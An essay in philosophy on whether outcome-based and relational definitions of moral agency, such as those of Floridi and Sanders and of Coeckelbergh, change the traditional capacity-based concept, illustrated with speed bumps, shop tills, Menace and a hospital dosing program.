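# Does defining moral agency by human relations or by outcomes change the concept?

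## What is a moral agent, and what is the charge against the newer definitions?

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly. On most accounts it can also answer for what it does, so others may ask for its reasons and praise or blame it. An ordinary adult is the standard example. Philosophers have usually explained why adults are moral agents by pointing to capacities such as free choice, deliberation and an understanding of right and wrong. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers have instead defined moral agency by the good and evil that an entity can cause, or by how people experience it and deal with it. They did so partly to include artificial agents, which are robots, programs and other built systems that act on their surroundings without step-by-step human direction. Critics reply that these newer definitions describe something other than moral agency.

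### Acting, causing and counting morally

Suppose an adult is driving toward a speed bump with an infant in the back seat, and a dog is running loose on the pavement. All four can cause harm. The driver can hit a pedestrian, the infant can distract the driver by screaming, the dog can bite someone, and the bump can throw a cyclist.

Something can cause harm without acting. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) follows a common philosophical view that an action is behaviour arising from intentional states, which are mental states directed at something, such as beliefs, desires and fears. If John drinks milk because he fears dehydration and believes that milk will help, he acts. If he blinks because sand has blown into his eye, he merely behaves, and a physical cause explains the blink. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian acts in this sense, but a speed bump does not. The bump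 has a purpose, unlike a pothole that slows cars just as well, but that purpose belongs to the designers and traffic planners. Brey points out that it would be false to say a car slowed down because the bump intended it to.

Whether a dog is an agent depends on the definition of agency. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, summarises a standard view that agency requires a mental state that causes behaviour, but not freedom or rationality. On this view a cat can be an agent and a plant cannot. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, counts both people and dogs as natural agents. Brey sets a stricter standard, tying action to rational thought. On all of these views, a dog is not a moral agent. It can want to bite the postman and can learn not to, but it cannot consider whether biting him would be wrong.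 An infant cannot yet consider whether it ought to scream either, which is why it makes sense for parents to comfort it instead of reproaching it.

The infant and the dog are still moral patients, beings that can be wronged whether or not they can do wrong. Kicking the dog wrongs the dog, while smashing the speed bump may wrong the residents who rely on it, but not the bump. A moral patient has moral standing, meaning it counts morally for its own sake.

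Arguments about moral standing do not automatically apply to moral agency, so the two need separate treatment. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, oppose using properties such as rationality or sentience to decide who deserves moral consideration. A reader could agree with them about standing and still think that an agent needs capacities of its own to do wrong. Some ethical theories make moral agency a condition of moral standing, but Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, treat that link as a further assumption and decline to make it.

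A speed bump is not a moral agent or, on any ordinary view, a moral patient. But a planner deciding where to put one has to consider whom it will protect and whom it may injure. The speed bump therefore belongs to the moral universe, which includes everything that moral thinking takes into account, whether as agent, as patient or in some other role. Much of the case for the newer definitions starts from the moral importance of artefacts. That importance places them in the moral universe, but the dispute is over whether it also makes them moral agents.

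### Three accounts of moral agency

The traditional account defines moral agency by the agent's own capacities, though its defenders disagree about which ones. Himma, for example, stresses free choice, deliberation and a grasp of moral rules, while Deborah Johnson stresses inner mental states that cause the agent's behaviour.

On the outcome-based account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders give the best-known version in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), where they drop free will and mental states as requirements.

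On the relational account, whether an entity is a moral agent, or whether people are justified in calling it one, depends on how others experience and treat it. Coeckelbergh defends an appearance-based version, in which people may ascribe moral agency to an entity to the extent that it appears to them as a moral agent when they interact with it. In the practice-based version, being a moral agent means taking part in practices of holding one another responsible. People do this through reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt.

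All of these accounts include the adult, and they differ most visibly over the dog. Floridi and Sanders are willing to call animals moral agents, and traditional accounts exclude them. For Coeckelbergh the verdict turns on appearance, and he doubts that pets appear to most people as moral agents. The speed bump fails nearly everywhere, since it does not initiate anything or learn from experience, and nobody experiences it as someone to reckon with. There are exceptions even so. Brey reports that Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, in joint work of 2004, counted the bump as a moral agent because it carries its designer's purpose, enforces a moral rule and affects moral patients. (This is the same Johnson who defends mental states as a condition of moral agency, so the word "agent" can shift its sense even within one author's work.)

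### The charge in four steps

Critics put the objection in different ways. Its steps are these:

1. Moral agency is by definition a matter of the agent's own capacities.
2. The newer accounts make moral agency depend on effects or on other people.
3. So the newer accounts define something other than moral agency.
4. The wish to include artificial agents does not justify the switch.

The first three steps form an argument about meaning. The fourth is a judgement about reasons and has to be assessed separately. Someone could accept that the newer accounts define something else and still welcome the change, just as astronomers knowingly changed the definition of "planet" in 2006 and left Pluto out. But if the newer accounts have not changed the definition, the criticism in the fourth step does not apply.

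The argument about meaning depends mostly on the words "by definition". Philosophers distinguish a concept, which is what a word is about, from a conception, which is a particular theory of that thing. Two people with opposed theories of justice can both be talking about justice. If the agent's capacities are part of the concept of moral agency, an account that leaves them out is about something else, just as a definition of "bachelor" would be if it left out being unmarried. If they are part of only the most widely held conception, the newer accounts are rival theories of moral agency, even if they are bad ones.

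The literature gives some support to each reading. Brey calls the traditional view the "standard conception" and says philosophers have no generally agreed definition of a moral agent, which makes it awkward to treat any list of capacities as true by definition. But he also thinks that if the term were used more broadly, people would lose the idea of a being who deliberates and answers for its actions, and that sounds like losing a concept. Behdadi and Munthe review the debate over artificial moral agents and conclude that confusion about key terms leaves it unclear how far the opponents are addressing the same question.

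Coeckelbergh makes a charge similar to the traditionalists', though his own account is relational. He argues that a thing's effects on us don't make it a moral agent, since nobody wants to hold a speed bump responsible for slowing traffic. He also describes Floridi and Sanders as lowering the threshold for moral agency. Refuting one of the two newer approaches therefore does not refute the other. The outcome-based account is still disputed. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) returns to Floridi's proposal, which takes its name from the claim that a system can be a source of good or evil without having a mind.

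### Three ways to reply

A defender of the newer accounts can deny that moral agency is by definition a matter of the agent's own capacities, and can find some support in Brey's description of the standard conception. He lists three features that existing definitions tend to stress: moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect them to keep to moral standards; and they are responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences. Expectation and accountability involve other people. But on Brey's account, we hold people responsible because they are capable of acting morally and we expect them to do so. If he is right, the social features depend on the capacity. The defender therefore has to show that relations to others help to make someone a moral agent, rather than arising only once someone is one. That claim fits most naturally with the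 practice-based account.

Another reply is that the newer accounts do not make moral agency depend on effects or on other people. Floridi and Sanders require an agent to respond to its surroundings, to change its state without an outside stimulus, and to change the rules by which its state changes. These are features of the system itself, and the ability to cause harm is arguably another. A critic can still object that these are the wrong capacities, but traditionalists already disagree among themselves about which capacities matter.

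Coeckelbergh makes the same denial in a different way. He writes that his approach does not expand the definition of moral agency, but rather the range of "others" with whom people have social dealings, so that it includes non-humans. People may ascribe "virtual" moral agency to a suitably convincing robot, and he leaves open what goes on inside the machine. Behdadi and Munthe describe a similar "as if" approach in the work of Linda Johansson, in which whoever shows the observable signs of the relevant capacities should be treated as having them, while the traditional concept stays the same. This reply avoids the charge, but if virtual moral agency is only a licence to treat something as a moral agent, it gives the robot a place in human practice without settling whether the robot is a moral agent.

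The remaining reply is to admit the change in meaning and defend it. Floridi and Sanders come close to this when they say the "cost" of their approach is that the class of moral agents grows to include artificial ones. A larger class does not by itself show a new meaning, since a biologist who discovers a beetle enlarges the class of beetles without changing the definition. But Floridi and Sanders do admit a change in meaning when they speak of "expanding the definition", in a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes.

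Anyone who proposes such a change must show that the new concept is useful, and the two sides agree on this more than the charge suggests. Brey also takes usefulness as the main test of a concept, and argues that a good concept brings out important aspects of a thing without hiding others. He applies this test to the proposal that all artefacts, even knives and bridges, can be moral agents. He accepts that the proposal draws attention to the moral role of technology, but rejects it because it blurs the difference between beings that deliberate and things that merely have moral effects. His argument about knives and bridges does not settle whether a program that learns can be a moral agent, since such a program resembles a human agent in more respects.

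Nobody can consistently use all the replies to defend the same account, because the definition cannot both have stayed the same and have been worth changing. But someone could use one reply to defend the outcome-based account and another to defend the relational account.

### What hangs on the answer

Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the choice between definitions should decide how people treat machines. They would ask directly which human practices should include artificial systems, and on what terms. But people still draw conclusions from the term "moral agent", first of all about blame. On the traditional account, if something is a moral agent, it is, roughly, open to blame when it does wrong. Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from blame. They use "accountability" for being the source of a good or evil act and "responsibility" for also having the intentional states that make praise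 or blame apt, and they attribute only accountability to artificial agents. Someone who hears that a program is a moral agent therefore cannot tell whether it is open to blame without knowing which definition is in use.

Responsibility for harm can also be hard to assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing and overconfidence all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame a single person. This difficulty arose without anyone needing to regard the machine as a moral agent. Systems that change their own behaviour make responsibility even harder to trace, because their makers can no longer fully predict or control them. Andreas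 Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap".

If such a system is a moral agent, people may feel entitled to stop looking for a responsible human. Grodzinsky and colleagues (2008) resist this in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. Their argument uses levels of abstraction, where a level is the set of observable features chosen to describe a system. A user may see a program that seems to run itself, while its designer sees a table of instructions that the program cannot modify. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This is plausible for a fixed table. But denying that a system is a moral agent does not by itself identify the human responsible. Several agents can also share responsibility for one harm, so calling the system a moral agent need not excuse anybody.

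Calling something a moral "agent" also suggests that it might respond to reasons. Brey observes that we can argue with a human being, offer reasons, persuade or threaten, but we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. When Brey wrote in 2014, the ability to exchange arguments in words still separated people from nearly all artefacts. It no longer does so as clearly, because conversational programs answer objections, give reasons and apologise. A person who is told that such a program is a moral agent will probably expect its apology to express regret, but nothing in the outcome-based definition supports that expectation.

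## What is the traditional definition, and how settled is it?

On the traditional account, a program's apology could express regret only if the program had the right capacities. Defenders of the account agree that adults are moral agents and dogs are not. They agree less about which capacities explain this difference, whether a moral agent must be conscious, and whether something people built could ever be one.

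### Aristotle and Kant

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily. An action must meet two conditions to be voluntary: it must originate in the agent, and the agent must know the particular circumstances. Someone carried off by the wind fails the first condition, and someone who unknowingly poisons a sick man with a drink meant to save him fails the second.

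These conditions alone do not separate an adult from a dog, because Aristotle thinks that children and animals also act voluntarily. They lack choice, by which he means a desire to act that results from deliberation. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, base a modern account of moral agency on Aristotle's theory of voluntary action. They add that a moral agent must be able to judge and decide in every area of life. A chess program's skill at choosing moves therefore does not make it even a limited moral agent.

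Kant emphasizes reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law, an ability he calls the will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, whereas a person can think "I ought not to cheat people" and act on that thought. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price. If the shopkeeper does so only because a good reputation brings in customers, his conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth. He is still a moral agent, since he could have acted from duty.

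Some philosophers call a cash machine "implicitly" ethical because it pays out the right amount, as an honest person would. Sison and Redín reply that only someone who can act from honesty can merely act in line with it. By this argument, a machine that cannot depart from its program is reliable but not honest, even implicitly.

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), names Kant as the best-known source of this conception of moral agency, but she finds that almost all moral theories share its assumption that people can choose how to act. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, but they also urge people to choose some actions over others, which makes sense only if people can choose. So a philosopher can believe that outcomes determine which actions are right without believing that outcomes determine who is a moral agent.

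### The conditions applied to one action

Suppose Ruth runs a shop. A customer buys a sandwich for five pounds, hands over a twenty-pound note that he thinks is a ten, and accepts five pounds in change. Ruth then notices the mistake and gives him the ten pounds he is still owed.

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma starts from the idea that a moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. He then asks what something must be like in order to be accountable. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote his full definition, which has four parts:

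1. A moral agent is an agent, so it can have intentional mental states that lead to action.
2. It can make free choices.
3. It can deliberate about what it ought to do.
4. It can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

Ruth meets all four conditions. She believes that the customer gave her a twenty, she wants to put the mistake right, and nobody forces her to. In Himma's example of someone who does not choose freely, another person has injected them with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. If Ruth had thrown the customer out in such a rage, she would not have chosen freely. She can also deliberate, by weighing her wish to keep the money against the customer's claim to it. She may not need to deliberate here, since the definition requires only the capacity.

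Himma divides the fourth condition into several abilities. Ruth needs moral concepts such as "wrong" and a grasp of basic principles, such as that people should not keep what belongs to others. She must also notice the fact that makes the principle relevant, that the note was a twenty, and see that keeping the extra ten would clearly violate it. She can be unsure about hard cases, such as whether to raise prices during a shortage, and still be a moral agent. Even if she kept the money she would be a moral agent, because the conditions concern what she is able to do.

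Johnson lists five conditions that apply to a single action, and Behdadi and Munthe condense them to four. First, the agent has internal mental states that together make up a reason for acting. Ruth has a belief about the note, a desire to be fair and an intention to return the money. Second, there is an outward, bodily event, which here is Ruth holding out a ten-pound note. Third, her mental states cause this movement. Fourth, the movement has an effect, since the customer now has the right change. Fifth, the effect falls on someone whom an action can help or harm.

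Suppose the customer pays at a self-service till instead. A sensor identifies the note as a twenty, the program calculates the change, and a motor pushes out fifteen pounds. Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. The till's internal states cause a physical event that affects a person. Computers can also have much graver effects, and she mentions a signal that turns off a life-support machine.

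The till fails the first condition, which Johnson calls the "kingpin" of the debate. In her view, computers do not have mental states. Even if we could describe them as having some, they would not have intentions to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom. We can explain the till's behaviour only by its causes, whereas we can explain Ruth's by both its causes and her reasons.

Johnson borrows from moral philosophy the idea that moral agency requires such mental states, and uses it to assess computers without trying to prove it. She admits that the contrast between inner states and outward behaviour comes from a long tradition of separating mind from body, and may therefore beg the question against non-human agents. Her argument will not persuade anyone who rejects the first condition or thinks a computer could meet it.

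### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Neither list includes consciousness, but Himma thinks his conditions presuppose it. The relevant kind is phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like for a being to be in a certain state, such as pain. The two main arguments Behdadi and Munthe find for requiring it are that moral judgement needs consciousness and that praise and blame would be pointless without it.

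#### Moral judgement

The first argument is that an agent needs feelings such as compassion to assess a situation competently. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, develops this argument by asking whether a zombie could be a moral agent. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A zombie Ruth would return the ten pounds and explain that the money belonged to the customer, but would feel nothing.

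Véliz argues that the zombie would not be a moral agent. One must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Something that feels nothing also cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. She regards algorithms as functional moral zombies, whose "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She thinks algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack feeling.

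Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. She considers four capacities that moral agency is supposed to require and concludes that a being without consciousness could have all of them.

The first condition for moral agency is the capacity to act. An action has to arise from mental states such as beliefs and intentions, but Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. A woman can take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without any experience accompanying that belief. A critic could reply that this woman is conscious and can call the belief to mind whenever she likes. But Semler also points out that the most popular theories of belief do not mention experience. They explain beliefs by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and something without experience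 could have any of these.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. Raffaele Rodogno argues that a being without moral emotions could not fully grasp the concept "morally wrong". He compares such a being to a blind person who identifies colours with a device but cannot grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or happy. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept "red" and can learn how colours affect people. Similarly, she says, a being that has never felt pain could know how pain changes what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

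The third is responsiveness to moral reasons. Semler imagines a man, Aleks, who can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer route that would injure nobody. To be responsive to moral reasons, Aleks has to notice the risk of injury, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to decide differently if the facts were different. Véliz thinks he must also "feel the pull" of the reason. Semler agrees that such feelings often help people act well, but says that they can also mislead people and that people sometimes make moral decisions without them.

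The last is moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving that explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee. People can also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though no human knows what that suffering is like.

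These last examples do not refute Véliz, because they involve conscious people who lack a particular experience. She claimed only that an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not that it must have experienced every kind of pain. Semler acknowledges this and also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, which makes her own claim partly speculative.

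Semler replies that Véliz needs to explain what this minimal experience contributes. It is not obvious why a being that had once stubbed its toe would understand exile better than one that had learned a great deal about suffering but never felt any. Semler argues that even ordinary sadness does not enable a person to understand someone else's depression. Véliz's best answer is probably that a single painful experience teaches a being what it is for something to be bad for someone, which no description can teach. Their disagreement is therefore about whether a being could learn from description alone that things matter to others. Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof on this question.

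#### Praise and blame

Himma's second argument is that it is irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious, because these responses make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. If Ruth had kept the money, the customer could have reproached her and she might have felt ashamed, whereas reproaching the till would achieve nothing.

Semler accepts that some praise would make no sense for a being without consciousness, such as praise meant to make it happy. But she thinks it could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because helping was right. She also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Blaming it could serve a purpose, since blame might prompt it to make amends.

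People also blame dead tyrants, who will never feel ashamed, so blame can be appropriate even when it has no effect on its target. Himma could reply that the tyrants were capable of shame when they committed their crimes, and that victims do not want amends without remorse. Semler recognises that philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson did, will probably reject her conclusion.

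Some philosophers already accept moral agents that are not conscious, because they regard corporations as moral agents. A company can have policies and make decisions, but few people think the company itself feels anything. This does not settle the dispute either, since a company has conscious members, and its moral agency may depend on theirs.

#### A limited kind of moral agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, ask whether an artificial system could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. They leave aside full moral agency, which they associate with consciousness and free will.

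Formosa and colleagues illustrate the idea with toasters. A toaster that burns someone's hand has a morally significant effect, and one with a warning light is designed with safety in mind. Neither is a moral agent in any substantial sense. A toaster that turned on its light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would come closer, but could do little else. They suggest that a system might count as a limited moral agent if it could identify moral considerations, weigh conflicting principles and reach decisions in a wide range of new situations. They think the most promising design would combine training with explicit ethical principles.

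This supports Semler less than it may seem to. Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, but they say they are not arguing that it doesn't. They also warn that what looks like moral deliberation may be only sophisticated pattern matching. They deny that the AI systems of early 2025 were agents even in the basic sense in which a bacterium is, because those systems pursued objectives that people had set. Semler reached a similarly negative verdict on existing systems in her doctoral thesis of the same year, but because they lack mental states.

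Formosa and colleagues think that a moral patient must be conscious, since it must be able to register that something has furthered or frustrated its interests. If they are right and a moral agent can lack consciousness, that agent may be able to wrong others even though no one can wrong it. Himma, however, says that moral agents are usually, if not always, moral patients too.

### Disputes inside and outside the account

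Semler and Himma disagree about consciousness, but both define moral agency by the agent's own capacities. They can both accept that if two beings have the same relevant capacities, then either both are moral agents or neither is. They disagree about which capacities are relevant. Semler thinks Ruth and her zombie double have the same relevant capacities, so both are moral agents. Véliz thinks the capacity for feeling is also relevant, so she can count Ruth as a moral agent and exclude the zombie.

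A philosopher who rejects this principle leaves the traditional account. They might say, for example, that two robots with identical capacities differ in moral agency because people hold only one of them responsible. They would be denying that any list of capacities can settle whether something is a moral agent, rather than proposing a different list.

Semler (2025) makes a similar distinction in the thesis just mentioned, *On Artificial Moral Agency*. She calls an account "accommodating" if it keeps the traditional conception and asks whether machines could satisfy it, and "revisionist" if it changes the definition so that they can. Coeckelbergh's appearance-based account and Floridi and Sanders's account are both revisionist in this sense. But Floridi and Sanders still require the system itself to have certain features, so an account can be revisionist without rejecting the principle about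 equal capacities if it replaces the traditional list of requirements with a very different one.

Philosophers disagree a good deal within the traditional account. Semler traces one dispute to Kant, whose followers emphasise reason, and Hume, whose followers emphasise emotion. Recent work on this dispute concerns people who are said to lack some form of empathy. Jeanette Kennett argues that moral agency does not require empathy, because she thinks autistic people lack it but can still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola replies by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which means representing what others feel, from affective empathy, which means feeling it with them. In her view, moral agency requires affective empathy, because autistic people have it and psychopaths lack it. Semler is not convinced, because psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly, or their moral agency might be impaired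 for other reasons, such as poor rational self-control.

Philosophers use the term "moral agent" to mean different things, and Semler finds eight meanings in the literature. A moral agent may be something that others expect to meet moral standards, has moral obligations, is accountable, is open to praise and blame, has moral worth, acts competently in moral matters, is autonomous, or is answerable to others. Something can be a moral agent in one of these senses but not another. For example, an eight-year-old who steals sweets may have an obligation not to steal but not be fully open to blame. Semler therefore distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them.

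This variety makes it even harder to treat any one list of capacities as true by definition. Himma describes the link between moral agency and accountability as a comparatively uncontroversial claim about the content of the concept, but he says only that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong are generally thought to be necessary and sufficient. This suggests that accountability is part of the concept, while the list of capacities is a theory of what accountability requires. A critic of the newer accounts can still claim that accountability must depend on some capacities of the agent, but that claim needs a separate argument.

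### Does it matter who made the agent?

Another of Johnson's reasons for denying that computers are moral agents is that artefacts have "the intentionality put into them by the intentional acts of their designers" (quoted in Behdadi and Munthe). The till, for example, is directed at giving the right change only because its designers made it that way. Johnson adds that computers will always be products of human behaviour and decisions, no matter how independently they come to operate. She cites Aristotle's remark that a product of craft has its origin in its maker, whereas natural things have their origin in themselves.

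Johnson still thinks computers matter morally. When a customer uses the till, the customer, the till and its designers all contribute to what happens, and she thinks moral evaluation should cover all three. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computers with people who act on behalf of others, though they see differences between the two. Both works tie what computers do to human purposes.

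Behdadi and Munthe call this line of thought the independence argument. On their reading, being designed by a moral agent counts against something being a moral agent, even if its features would otherwise qualify it. Suppose engineers built a perfect copy of Ruth, which could deliberate, feel shame and apply moral rules as well as she can. If the copy's origin disqualified it, two beings with the same capacities would differ in moral agency. That difference would depend on a past relation to someone else, the designer, so this version of the argument conflicts with the principle that Himma and Semler can both accept.

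Semler objects that humans are not fully independent either, since genes, evolution and parents shape them. Johnson could reply that evolution has no intentions and that parents do not specify their children's desires. But Semler adds that some people believe a god designed humans. They generally still regard one another as moral agents, so they cannot consistently hold that having an intelligent designer rules out moral agency. Himma avoids the problem because he distinguishes natural from artificial agents by their origins but applies the same conditions to both. He also allows that something, such as a clone, could be both natural and artificial.

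One way to make the independence argument more plausible is to treat a machine's origin as evidence that it lacks a capacity. Sison and Redín argue that a machine can work out how to reach a goal, but that the goal comes from an algorithm that humans ultimately designed. A moral agent, by contrast, can choose its goals. The objection then concerns what the machine can do now, so it fits the traditional account. But it would no longer apply to an artificial agent that could examine and change its own goals. Johnson's phrase "no matter how independently" suggests that she wants a stronger conclusion.

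The other way is to argue that an agent's history affects whether its values are really its own. Formosa and colleagues explain that theories of human autonomy often include such a condition. Harry Frankfurt held that people are autonomous if they can form and act on desires about their own desires, for instance by wanting to be someone who wants to be honest. His critics reply that an oppressive upbringing can lead people to endorse the desires it gave them. On the critics' view, two people could reflect equally well on the same values and still differ in autonomy, because only one acquired them through oppression. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people formed by severe oppression, since others impose the systems' "values" through training.

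The comparison shows that history already plays a part in accounts of human agency, but it does not fully support Johnson's conclusion. Someone with an oppressive upbringing may be less than fully autonomous, but we still think she can act wrongly, and we often hold her responsible when she does. If imposed values do not disqualify her as a moral agent, they cannot by themselves disqualify a machine.

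Traditionalists can drop the independence argument, since Himma's conditions do not depend on it. If they keep it, they can no longer object to relational accounts merely for relying on more than the agent's own capacities. They would have to explain why an agent's relation to its maker matters when its relations to the people around it do not. One possible explanation is that the maker's choices help determine the agent's goals, whereas other people's opinions of a finished machine usually do not change them.

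## What does it mean to define moral agency by outcomes?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders define moral agency by what an observer can record. They set aside questions about free will and mental states, and also whether a machine's goals are its own or its designer's, which is hard to tell by watching the machine. They first explain what it is to describe a system, then which systems are agents, and then which agents are moral agents. Floridi restates the account and replies to later objections in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

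### Choosing a level of abstraction

Floridi imagines overhearing three people discuss something they don't name, probably a car. Anne, who may buy it, mentions that it has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed that the engine isn't the original. Carole, an economist, complains about the price of spare parts. Each describes it by different features, and none of them is wrong.

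Anne, Ben and Carole are using different levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of "observables". An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of what it stands for. "Number of previous owners", for example, can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system's state is the values of all the observables at one moment, so the state changes when any of these values changes.

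Floridi thinks that some words, including "agent", have no definition that holds at every level. He draws a comparison with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent, without defining intelligence in general. Floridi and Sanders likewise first choose the observables and then ask whether a system qualifies as an agent.

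Floridi denies that this makes all levels equally good. People choose a level for a reason, and he says they have to justify that reason. For example, a buyer who wants a reliable car but ignores the engine has chosen a bad level.

### Three tests for being an agent

Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and they treat all three as observable features. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience. They add these requirements because, at a very coarse level, anything that has an effect on its surroundings is an agent. That would include an earthquake, which Floridi thinks is a mistake.

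Floridi applies these tests to things that a video camera has recorded for thirty seconds. Some of his verdicts are:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the person is an agent. The pendulum is autonomous because it keeps moving while nothing in the recording pushes it, so "autonomy" here means far less than it does in theories of human autonomy like Frankfurt's. The verdicts also depend on how long the recording runs. If it ran long enough to show the rock eroding, the rock would count as interactive.

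Floridi's main example is Menace, a device for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator picks one at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads of the same colours, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

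Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent but cannot see it learn. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it is not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is also adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator follows the same instructions throughout. The apparent change in the rules is only a change in the number of beads, which is part of Menace's state, so at this level it is not adaptable and not an agent.

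The same is true of software that learns. Users see its behaviour change, while anyone who reads the code sees it follow fixed rules. Floridi considers the users' level appropriate for most commercial software, because users are not allowed to read the code. Oddly, this means a manufacturer could help to make its program an agent by keeping the code secret.

Engineers often use "agent" in a similarly undemanding sense. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) says that a technical definition may cover both humans and thermostats and still suit people who want to build artificial agents. Some authors use "artificial moral agent" in this technical sense too, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that questions about responsibility and rights then do not arise. Floridi and Sanders want more than a technical label, since they think their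 agents can do good and evil.

### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. They define moral agents as agents that can perform such actions.

Floridi illustrates this with two carers, H and W, filmed by a hospital security camera. Both respond to the patient's condition, make decisions without prompting, and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient, while W cures her. One is a human and the other is an artificial agent, but a viewer cannot tell from the recording which is which. Floridi argues that anyone who cannot tell them apart should accept both as moral agents.

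This argument works only if the recording shows everything that matters for moral agency. A wax apple can look the same as a real one in a photograph without being an apple. A traditionalist will say that the recording omits what makes the human carer a moral agent, such as her ability to consider whether killing the patient would be wrong. Floridi's answer depends on his replies to objections about intention and freedom, which are discussed below.

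The criterion identifies who can act morally or immorally. It is not a form of consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine which actions are right. Floridi says the criterion leaves open whether we should judge agents' actions by results, intentions or principles.

Floridi and Sanders judge an agent good or evil using a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns a single value. People compare this value with a limit they have agreed on, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if some action violates it.

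### A worked example

Suppose a hospital program controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. Every hour the patient enters a pain score from 0 to 10, and the program chooses a dose. At night it also gives doses on its own schedule, without waiting for a score. It checks whether each dose eased the pain and adjusts the dose it gives for that score in future. The doctors have decided that no patient should receive more than 20 milligrams in any four hours.

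The threshold function here adds up the doses from the last four hours, and the tolerance is 20. The program starts treating a new patient:

| Hour | Dose (mg) | Total over the last four hours (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 |

For the first four hours the program is morally good. In the fifth hour the total is 5 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 21, which is over the limit, so the program is morally evil. It did not need to intend any harm, and the dose that took the total over the limit was no larger than the one it gave in hour 3.

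Changing the threshold can change whether a program counts as good or bad. Floridi discusses an email filter that learns which messages its user wants. In earlier work, he and Sanders had treated any wrongly filtered message as a bad action. Because the filter keeps learning, he now finds it more realistic to call it good if it misfilters no more than a fixed percentage of messages. Similarly, if the doctors let the dosing program exceed 20 milligrams in up to 1 per cent of hours, and it does so once in 200 hours (0.5 per cent), it counts as good, even though the patient has received the same doses as when it counted as bad.

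Human beings therefore still decide what counts as good. Floridi accepts this, and says that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders had already built human value judgements into their mathematical definition of good and evil. People can also choose a poor threshold. A program that never gave any painkiller would stay within the 20-milligram limit but leave the patient in agony. Floridi's example of a hospital thermostat avoids this problem because its threshold function measures how far the patients' actual well-being is from their desired well-being.

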